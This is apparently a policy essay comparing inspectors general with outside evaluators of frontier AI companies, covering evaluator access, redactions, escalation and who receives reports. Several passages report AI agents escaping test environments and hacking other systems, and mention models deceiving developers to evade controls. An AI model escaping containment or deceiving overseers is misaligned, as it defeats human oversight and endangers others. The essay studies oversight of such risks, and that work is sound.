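| Records | All that relate to the agency's programmes | Private risk report, scores and training measurements; Anthropic could decline requests | Selected test results, transcripts and monitoring records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
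| Live systems | Often direct use of databases, though the law speaks of records and materials | Internal tools, on company equipment | Selected models, some of them unreleased, on site |
| Staff | Employees must generally answer questions | Interviews with researchers | For Apollo, contacts whom OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Part of the agency's records | METR reported on staff polls held in Slack | None, according to Von Arx |
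| Duration | Permanent | Permanent, under Amodei's promise | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| If the organisation refuses | Report to the agency head and Congress | No authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, according to Gyges | For Transluce, appeal to executives and a board committee |

Both chief executives used their own employees as the standard, and in-house safety staff probably see more than any visitor. They work with the company's code, models and monitoring systems every day, and they hear about problems in meetings and messages without having to know what to ask for. But this access comes with the job, and the company can restrict it or hold it against them. Jasmine Wang's access to an executive's email, for example, became part of the dispute over her dismissal.

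Internal auditors have a stronger formal claim to access, because professional standards call for a board-approved charter that guarantees it. There is little sign that internal auditors at any frontier developer have used such access to examine the risks of AI models.

### Three levels of access

The companies' descriptions of access as "employee-like" or "deep" would be easier to judge if everyone used the same scale. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose one based on how much of the model an evaluator can use, how much the company reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has.

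| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator asks questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
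| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The European Code of Practice expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define that in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to phrases in the Code, with AL1 as "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative" processes. They expect these matches to change as practice improves.

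They argue for deeper access mainly because it reduces false negatives, cases where testers miss a model's dangerous capability. A tester who can use only the public version of a model may see a refusal and be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards are hiding it. More time also helps, because evaluators can fix faulty tests and run them again. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

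The scale fits embedded evaluation only loosely, because Charnock and colleagues designed it for testing what a model can do. In its study of Anthropic's research, METR had extensive information but did not use the unreleased models, so no single level describes its access. The scale also doesn't grade interviews with staff or remedies for a refused request. A company could offer AL3 access to a model and still prevent evaluators from learning how executives decided to release it.

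### Trade secrets and classified files

Security matters more at an AI company than in most agencies because a leak can give away the product. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and someone who copies it can run the model without the company's safeguards. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and knowing how the safeguards work helps people get around them. The Department of Agriculture also has confidential information, but it has no competitors that could use a leak to overtake it.

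Evaluators add to the danger even when they act in good faith. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work with several companies, as METR and Apollo do, may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Evaluators can also be easier targets than the companies they examine. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it considered both near-misses and spent more on security. It also limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames.

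Some IGs routinely handle secrets at least as sensitive. Their investigators obtain security clearances, read files in secure rooms and store their notes under the same rules as the agency's own staff. They can write one report for people with clearance and another for the public. IGs normally keep the right to see files that are secret, though secrecy affects who does the work and where.

The Justice Department's inspector general relied on this kind of access when examining the FBI's secret surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The office reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. In December 2019 it reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to the surveillance court, which it could not have found without the classified files. Investigators still could not show classified documents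 to James Comey, the FBI's former director, who agreed to an interview but did not ask for his security clearance to be reinstated.

An organisation can also use clearances to block an inquiry. In 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, tried to examine their role in a warrantless surveillance programme. It closed the inquiry because President Bush denied its staff the clearances they needed. The staff received the clearances the next year, under a new Attorney General, and reopened the case.

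OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff carries a similar risk. The company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are all reasonable grounds, but a company could use any of them to exclude a critic. That would be harder if it had to give its reasons in writing to a board committee.

Commercial secrecy has also kept METR's evidence from a legislature. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee that the company would not provide METR's unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Congressional committees, by contrast, hear GAO's findings about highly classified weapons.

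Companies can reduce the risk of leaks without withholding files from evaluators. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and on-site reading rooms. They also mention escorts and a liaison who coordinates the evaluation, but these people could easily become minders. A company could avoid this by letting its security staff supervise how evaluators handle files but not sit in on interviews.

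## The right to publish and to escalate

Access lets a watchdog find a problem, but to get the problem fixed, the watchdog usually has to tell someone other than the people responsible for it. Publishing means releasing a finding to everyone, while escalating means taking it quickly to a higher authority, often in confidence and before the watchdog has all the facts.

The rights to publish and to escalate suit different problems. If an evaluator discovered how an AI model could break out of its test environment, publishing the method would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, so the evaluator should tell the board first. If a company's public risk report rested on bad evidence, telling only the board would leave the report's readers misled. A watchdog can have one right without the other. A military inspector general, for example, can take a problem straight to the commander but does not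 normally publish findings.

### How an IG reports

The semiannual report is a statutory IG's slowest tool. It covers serious problems, overdue recommendations, refusals to hand over information and attempts to interfere with the office. Because each report goes to the agency head first, Congress might not read about a problem found on 1 October until the end of May.

Since 2016 the law has required inspectors general (IGs) to post audits, inspections and evaluations that contain recommendations online within three days of giving the agency head the final version. The agency normally comments on a draft, but the head cannot delay the posting. IGs leave out classified and other legally protected information. Reports on the conduct of individuals follow looser rules, and many are never published in full.

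An IG can report a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem in a seven-day letter, which the agency head must send to Congress within a week. The head can attach comments disputing any part of the letter but cannot edit it.

Charles Sheehan, the acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency, used the procedure on 29 October 2019 to report that the agency's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, had refused to cooperate with an audit and an investigation. One question was how Jackson had obtained a scientist's testimony to Congress before she gave it. The agency's head, Andrew Wheeler, sent the letter to Congress on the seventh day, with a legal memo disputing it. The letter could not force Jackson to answer, and he left for a mining association in early 2020.

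IGs rarely send these letters. The law does not define "serious or flagrant", and an IG who accuses the agency this publicly may lose the cooperation that all other audits depend on. The facts are often incomplete when a letter would be most useful, and a letter can alert the suspects in a criminal investigation. An IG who only wants Congress to know something can brief committee staff informally instead.

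The letter may still matter as a threat. An agency head who knows that an IG could send one has a reason to release the documents or suspend the programme first, to avoid having to deliver the accusation to Congress in person. This is plausible but hard to prove, because no letter is sent when the threat works.

### The 2019 intelligence complaint

Intelligence employees can use a related procedure to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress through an IG, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. In 2019, this procedure failed at first.

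On 12 August an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the IG of the intelligence community, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead of forwarding it to Congress. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" because it was about the president, who is not a member of the intelligence community. On that reading, the seven-day deadline for forwarding it did not apply.

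Atkinson disagreed, but he did not send the complaint himself. On 9 September he told the committees that it existed and that they had not received it, without describing its contents. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, subpoenaed Maguire four days later and made the dispute public. Journalists soon reported that the complaint concerned Trump and a foreign leader, and on 24 September the Senate unanimously called for its release. The committees received it the next day, 30 days after Atkinson sent it to Maguire.

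The law barred the director from editing a complaint but didn't settle who decided whether the law applied. Atkinson got around this by telling the committee that a complaint was being withheld. That was enough because the committee could issue subpoenas and the subject was explosive. A less explosive complaint might have stayed with the director. Nearly 70 IGs protested against the legal opinion, and in 2022 Congress gave the intelligence community's IG sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. Trump had removed Atkinson in April 2020, before the change.

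### What companies let evaluators publish

Outside evaluators of AI models at first had no right to publish their findings. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It later asked people not to call this work an audit, explaining in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had no right to disclose what it found outside the companies.

Under a full veto, the company decides whether the evaluator's report is released. METR still accepted a veto for its October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A company can also have a right to edit. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved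 the final text.

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 removed the companies' right to approve the public report. They could still redact their own non-public information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. METR said it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It did so because its work relies on good relationships with the companies, it explained.

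| Arrangement | The organisation's control over the text | What the watchdog can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Complete | Nothing without permission |
| METR's October 2026 review | Veto, and redaction of any part | METR stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's early 2026 pilot | Redaction of non-public information, and silent exit | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
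| METR's November 2026 assessment | Redaction of non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information, and attestation of what employees say | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
| Statutory IG | Comments, with rare powers to prohibit a report | Almost anything that the law does not protect |

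Normally, only evaluators who test a model that anyone can use are free to publish without the company having a say. Evaluators inside the company see much more, but they usually have to give up some freedom to publish in return for that access.

### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic used its redaction right heavily in METR's study of AI's effect on the company's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

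Part of this is open to inspection. METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

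METR relied on more than the index, but most of its other evidence is missing. The kinds of evidence it said it could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting more from the same computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks are especially important because, if AI is speeding up the development of better AI, a shortage of computing power or data could slow the process down. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR found no such obstacle. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz called unfortunate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

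Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger that METR was measuring. However, the redactions also prevent outsiders from seeing the evidence on whether the acceleration is likely to continue. In October Anthropic had said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks, but the November report included many conclusions and much less of the evidence.

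Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split. It could tell readers about the change, but a right to publish is little help when the evaluator can't complete the check.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

The written terms give Apollo Research more protection against redaction than METR had. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training gives models an incentive to do and the other on tests, how the models are used inside OpenAI, and whether misbehaviour is detectable. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It calls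 its freedom to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the pilot.

The condition is tighter for what employees say, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish that only if it found the gap in the system's logs or got OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

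An employee may misremember or know only part of the story, which is a sensible reason for the rule. IGs deal with the same problem by comparing testimony with documents and printing the agency's objections alongside their findings. Attestation goes further by giving the examined organisation a say over the testimony against it. It also makes interviews least useful when an engineer knows something that nobody wrote down.

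The freedom to talk about conditions has already been of some use. According to EconoTimes, Apollo's head of research complained in December that OpenAI had narrowed the assignment. OpenAI disputed his account, but readers learned of the disagreement while the assessment was still under way. Under a full veto, readers might never have heard of it.

### Conclusions without the evidence

A reader who cannot see the evidence has to judge a conclusion by who reached it and by whether the opposite conclusion would have reached the reader. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four are unfavorable, and it vetoes publication of three of those four. The public sees six favorable reviews and one unfavorable one, so the company appears to fail one review in seven when it actually failed four in ten. Anyone who knew about the veto would have to put less trust in even the honest favorable reviews.

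Redaction with disclosure largely avoids this problem if the company cannot suppress the conclusion. METR's record gives some reason to believe that it reaches its conclusions independently. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR still accepted the claim because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. In November, METR judged that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani).

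An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written either. But rapid progress is not obviously bad news for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was that month. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) notes that Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with METR. In this letter, the chair of a House of Commons committee requests the unredacted text in confidence.

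Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team did not fully agree. Other experts might have settled on a lower number from the same figures. The published benchmark analysis supports some acceleration, though not a precise rate. The 80% share for AI is mostly METR's opinion, and the finding about bottlenecks depends heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

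Cotra (2026) had argued for a stricter standard that September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In her view, readers may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but as far as possible they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and a company gains less by picking a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary to protect intellectual property. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to the standard, since a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well short of the standard Cotra described.

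Redactions can hide evidence that would change how people read even a sound report. When the Justice Department's IG published its Carter Page findings in December 2019, several footnotes were blacked out. Officials declassified them the following April, revealing that the FBI had been warned that Russian disinformation might have contaminated some of the material it relied on. American officials who classify a document normally have to set a date or event for declassifying it. An AI company could similarly put an expiry date on each redaction. A training measurement that would help a rival today might be of little use to one in two years, and readers could then check METR's judgement against it.

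### Escalation from inside the company

Safety researchers on a company's staff generally cannot publish confidential findings, so they depend more on escalation. At OpenAI, the route Caputo described led to the board through the Safety Advisory Group, whose members were appointed by the chief executive, so researchers could bypass the chief executive only if those appointees let them. Transluce, a visitor for six weeks, has a clearer right to escalate because it can go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

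Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer. The company also promised a way to report the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. This process formally bypasses the chief executive, but the first recipient is normally a senior manager who takes part in the decisions being reported. By November 2026 the officer was McCandlish, who had publicly defended the redactions to METR's report.

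Google DeepMind's safety councils are part of management, so employees who take a concern to them do not bypass management. As a listed company, Alphabet must let employees send confidential complaints about accounting to its board's audit committee, but this requirement does not cover concerns about a dangerous model.

California's SB-53 has created the clearest way to bypass management. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer accused of wrongdoing in it. A complaint about the chief executive should therefore reach the board without going through them. It may arrive late, because a quarter is most of the roughly 110 days between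 major releases.

A company could close that gap with its own version of the seven-day letter. The head of safety would send a warning to the chief executive and the chair of the board safety committee at the same time, and the chief executive would have a few days to add comments. The head of safety would decide what was serious enough to send, which would prevent the dispute that delayed the 2019 complaint. These letters would probably be as rare as the federal ones, with the additional reason that the chief executive at most AI companies could dismiss the person who wrote one.

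## Who outside the company receives the watchdog's reports

A right to escalate is of little use without somebody to escalate to. A statutory IG can escalate to Congress, which can hold a hearing on a report, compel people to testify and hand over documents, and change the agency's budget or the law.

Congress used all four powers in 2014. On 28 May the IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that 1,700 veterans in Phoenix were waiting for a doctor's appointment but were not on the official waiting list. A sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 115 days for a first appointment, while Phoenix managers had reported 24. A House committee had already subpoenaed the department's emails about the lists, and it then questioned officials at several hearings. The secretary, Eric Shinseki, resigned two days after the report. By August Congress had passed a law that provided about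 $16 billion, mostly for private care and more staff, and made it easier to dismiss the department's senior executives.

The IG established the facts, but the managers in Phoenix would have had little to fear if the report had gone to a body that could only read it. A report is effective only if its recipient can act on it, so candidates for Congress's role at an AI company should be judged by whether they have the same four powers.

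| Recipient | Hold hearings | Compel evidence | Affect the money | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, over a federal agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the budget | Yes |
| California's emergency services office | No | Not under SB-53 | No, though the state's attorney general can seek fines | No |
| The EU's AI Office | No | Yes | Yes, through fines | It can restrict a model's sale |
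| State attorneys general | No, but they can question witnesses in court | Yes | Yes, through penalties and settlements | Only for the company they sue |
| A House of Commons committee | Yes | In theory, within the UK | No | It can only recommend |
| Signatories of voluntary accords | No | No | No | Only by agreement |
| Investors | At shareholder meetings | Mainly by suing | Yes, by selling shares | They can vote on directors |
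| Insurers | No | As a condition of cover | Yes, through premiums | Through the terms of a policy |
| The public | No | Only by suing | By not buying the product | Through elections |

### Regulators in California and Brussels

Under SB-53, companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. A developer has 15 days to tell the office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. This requirement overlaps with METR's study because using AI to speed up research is an internal use.

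The law defines an incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns events that kill or injure people. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

The bigger weakness is that the company writes the summaries, whereas in the federal model the inspector general, not the agency head, writes the semiannual report to Congress. SB-53 does not require the company to send an evaluator's full report, and it does not give the office power to demand the evidence. The office can pass what it receives to the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, and from 2027 it must produce an anonymised annual report.

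The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is in a much stronger position. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) agree to send it a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must include any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or justify having used none. They also agree to report serious incidents, within two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

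Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act also lets the Commission demand further information it needs to check compliance, and requires its officials to protect trade secrets. A company would therefore find it hard to withhold an evaluator's unredacted report merely because it was commercially sensitive.

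The Commission may be about to use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since at least mid-October, the Commission had reportedly been asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

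The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. This matters for embedded evaluators because they mostly study what happens before a release. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could demand a report about a model on sale in Europe but might not be able to demand one about the company's internal research.

### State attorneys general

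In the United States, state attorneys general have long experience of getting evidence from companies. They can usually demand documents before they sue and question executives under oath afterwards. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

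A watchdog's report could be strong evidence in such a case, because a company that has read a warning cannot easily claim that it did not know. But this gives the company a reason not to commission the report, or to have its lawyers commission it and then claim legal privilege. An agency cannot avoid scrutiny this way, because it does not decide whether its IG writes a report.

Attorneys general also tend to act after people have been harmed, so they would be poor recipients for a warning about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

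### What companies have promised in voluntary accords

Governments have also asked companies to accept outside evaluation voluntarily. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to consider the results of evaluations by outside bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests what companies could disclose to put this into practice, including which outside bodies will test a model, with what resources and for how many weeks. A government with this information could object to a rushed test before it happened.

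OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls and outside evaluation. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that each company's directors would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

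The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

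None of these dated commitments requires a company to show the auditor's report to the task force. The company hires the auditor, and its directors read the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges that the Accord's provision for independent assessments contains a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

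British financial regulators have a better arrangement. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a bank to commission a report from an outside expert they have approved. The bank pays, but the regulator receives the report. The White House could ask AI companies for a similar arrangement without setting up a new agency, although it would need staff who can understand the auditors' reports.

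The administration may have made incident reporting compulsory. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of other outlets' coverage, all AI companies have had to report security incidents to the federal government and fix the causes since 9 October. The task force oversees the rule, but the penalties are unclear. Incident reports would show the government what had already gone wrong, whereas an auditor might notice a failing control before it led to an incident.

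The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has wider international support but is vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. An alert could help another signatory protect itself, but would not give anyone the power to make the company that sent it change its behavior.

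### The Commons committee and METR's report

The best test so far of a legislature as a recipient of watchdog reports comes from the United Kingdom, where a committee of MPs tried to obtain the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's November report.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already studying the subject and had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in September to give evidence. Its planned questions included whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). Senior staff from all four companies appeared on 13 October, and the committee published a report on AI safety on 18 November.

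Nine days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic's Pip White to ask for the unredacted report by 4 December and for the basis of each redaction. According to Faisal (2026) in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, the committee would also accept the missing material in another form.

White refused on the day of the deadline, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating the company's concern about speeding up other developers. She did not justify the redactions individually. She described the loss of outside verification as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

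Her letter also mentioned that Dario Amodei had just proposed principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The refusal fits poorly with that proposal, because legislators cannot sensibly set a speed limit without knowing how fast the process is going, and METR's most informative evidence of that speed was in the redacted passages.

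Byrne wrote back the same day. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material out of the public version, but argued that Anthropic could still give it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He said his committee needed the evidence to judge the risks facing the country. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

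Byrne's second request largely answers the objection White had raised, because rivals would not see a confidential copy. The copy could still leak, or the MPs could change their minds and publish it. Anthropic has some reason to worry about publication. In December 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and parliamentary privilege protected the committee from legal action. The Intelligence and Security Committee is the closest British equivalent of the American committees that GAO briefs in secret, but its job is to oversee the intelligence agencies.

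As a possible compromise, members of Byrne's committee could read the report at Anthropic's London office without taking a copy, as evaluators already do with sensitive files at some companies.

### What the committee could compel

Byrne's second letter cited no power to compel disclosure, though the committee formally has one. The Commons authorises its select committees to "send for persons, papers and records". If somebody in the UK ignores a formal summons, the committee can ask the whole House to find them in contempt.

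The House of Commons has only weak means of punishing people who defy it. It last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880, and lawyers doubt that it could do either today. Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, but he still became the prime minister's chief adviser that July.

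The power can still work in the right circumstances, as it did with the Facebook documents. The founder of a small American software company had them with him on a visit to London in November 2018. The Serjeant at Arms, the official responsible for order in the Commons, delivered a demand for them to the founder's hotel, and the founder eventually handed them over. Mark Zuckerberg, who stayed abroad, declined repeated invitations to appear before the same committee.

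White works for Anthropic in the UK, so the committee could summon her. But if she does not have the report, the committee could not easily force the parent company in San Francisco to send it to her. The Seoul commitments would not help much, because they mention a company's home government, which for Anthropic is the American government. A congressional committee could subpoena the report, with criminal penalties for defying the subpoena.

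The committee can still question witnesses in public and recommend a law. In response to the committee's first letter, Anthropic also conceded the verification problem in writing, which helps legislators decide how much weight to give METR's conclusions.

### Investors, insurers and the public

Public investors became possible recipients of the watchdog's reports when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. They can sell their shares, vote on some directors and sue if the company misleads them. They also have a right to know about serious legal risks, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

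However, investors mainly care about how much money a danger could cost the company. An investor who learned that a model was dangerous might also prefer to sell their shares quietly before anyone else found out.

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents, because they pay for them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect its customers' boilers and could refuse to cover an unsafe one. An AI insurer could similarly demand an evaluator's full report before setting a premium. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and each explosion did limited damage. Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes, and the losses could exceed what they could pay. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to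 exclude AI risks from corporate policies, which would leave them no reason to read reports about those risks.

Members of the public can stop buying a product or vote for a party that promises regulation, but both take time and require many people to act together. A lawsuit needs fewer people. Duball describes a class action that a law firm and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. If the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, though the court might keep the most sensitive ones under seal.

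### Recipients that depend on the company or want its technology

If a watchdog reports to a government, the officials who read its findings may be too close to the companies to act on them. In the UK, Matt Clifford, who had advised two prime ministers on AI, took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what assessment of the conflict of interest the government had made, and what stopped commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs. After Clifford resigned from ARIA, Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between public posts and technology companies. These questions did not establish any misconduct, but officials who hope to work for a company later have a reason to be lenient when its watchdog reports a problem.

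A government body can also depend on the companies for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in early September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. In December, however, a minister told an MP that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" and described its relationship with developers, including Anthropic, as strong (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Access may have resumed by then, but an institute that can lose it at any time has a reason to avoid quarrels with developers.

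Governments may also want the technology for themselves. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A presidential order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but gave the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the White House Accord. If an evaluator reported that a model was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, an intelligence agency might see a reason to buy it where a regulator would see a reason for delay.

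A customer that wants a product can still oversee it well, because it has good reason to find out about defects that would affect its own use. Congress wanted the Navy's frigates but cut their funding when GAO reported that the design was unfinished. The conflict of interest is worse when the danger falls mainly on other people, or when the customer values the ability that makes the product dangerous.

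Federal law reduces this problem for IGs by requiring that their reports go to committees of both houses of Congress, where members of the opposing party can read them. An evaluator's contract could likewise name two recipients with different interests, such as the AI Office and a legislative committee that has agreed to confidentiality rules. A second recipient increases the risk of a leak but makes it harder for a single government to ignore an inconvenient report.

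## Confidential complaints and employee disclosures

A watchdog often learns of a problem from an employee who may be risking their job by reporting it. Complaint systems offer three kinds of protection that people often confuse. With anonymous reporting, not even the watchdog knows who complained. With confidential reporting, the watchdog knows but does not tell the complainant's managers. Protection from retaliation bars the employer from punishing complainants, even if it knows who they are.

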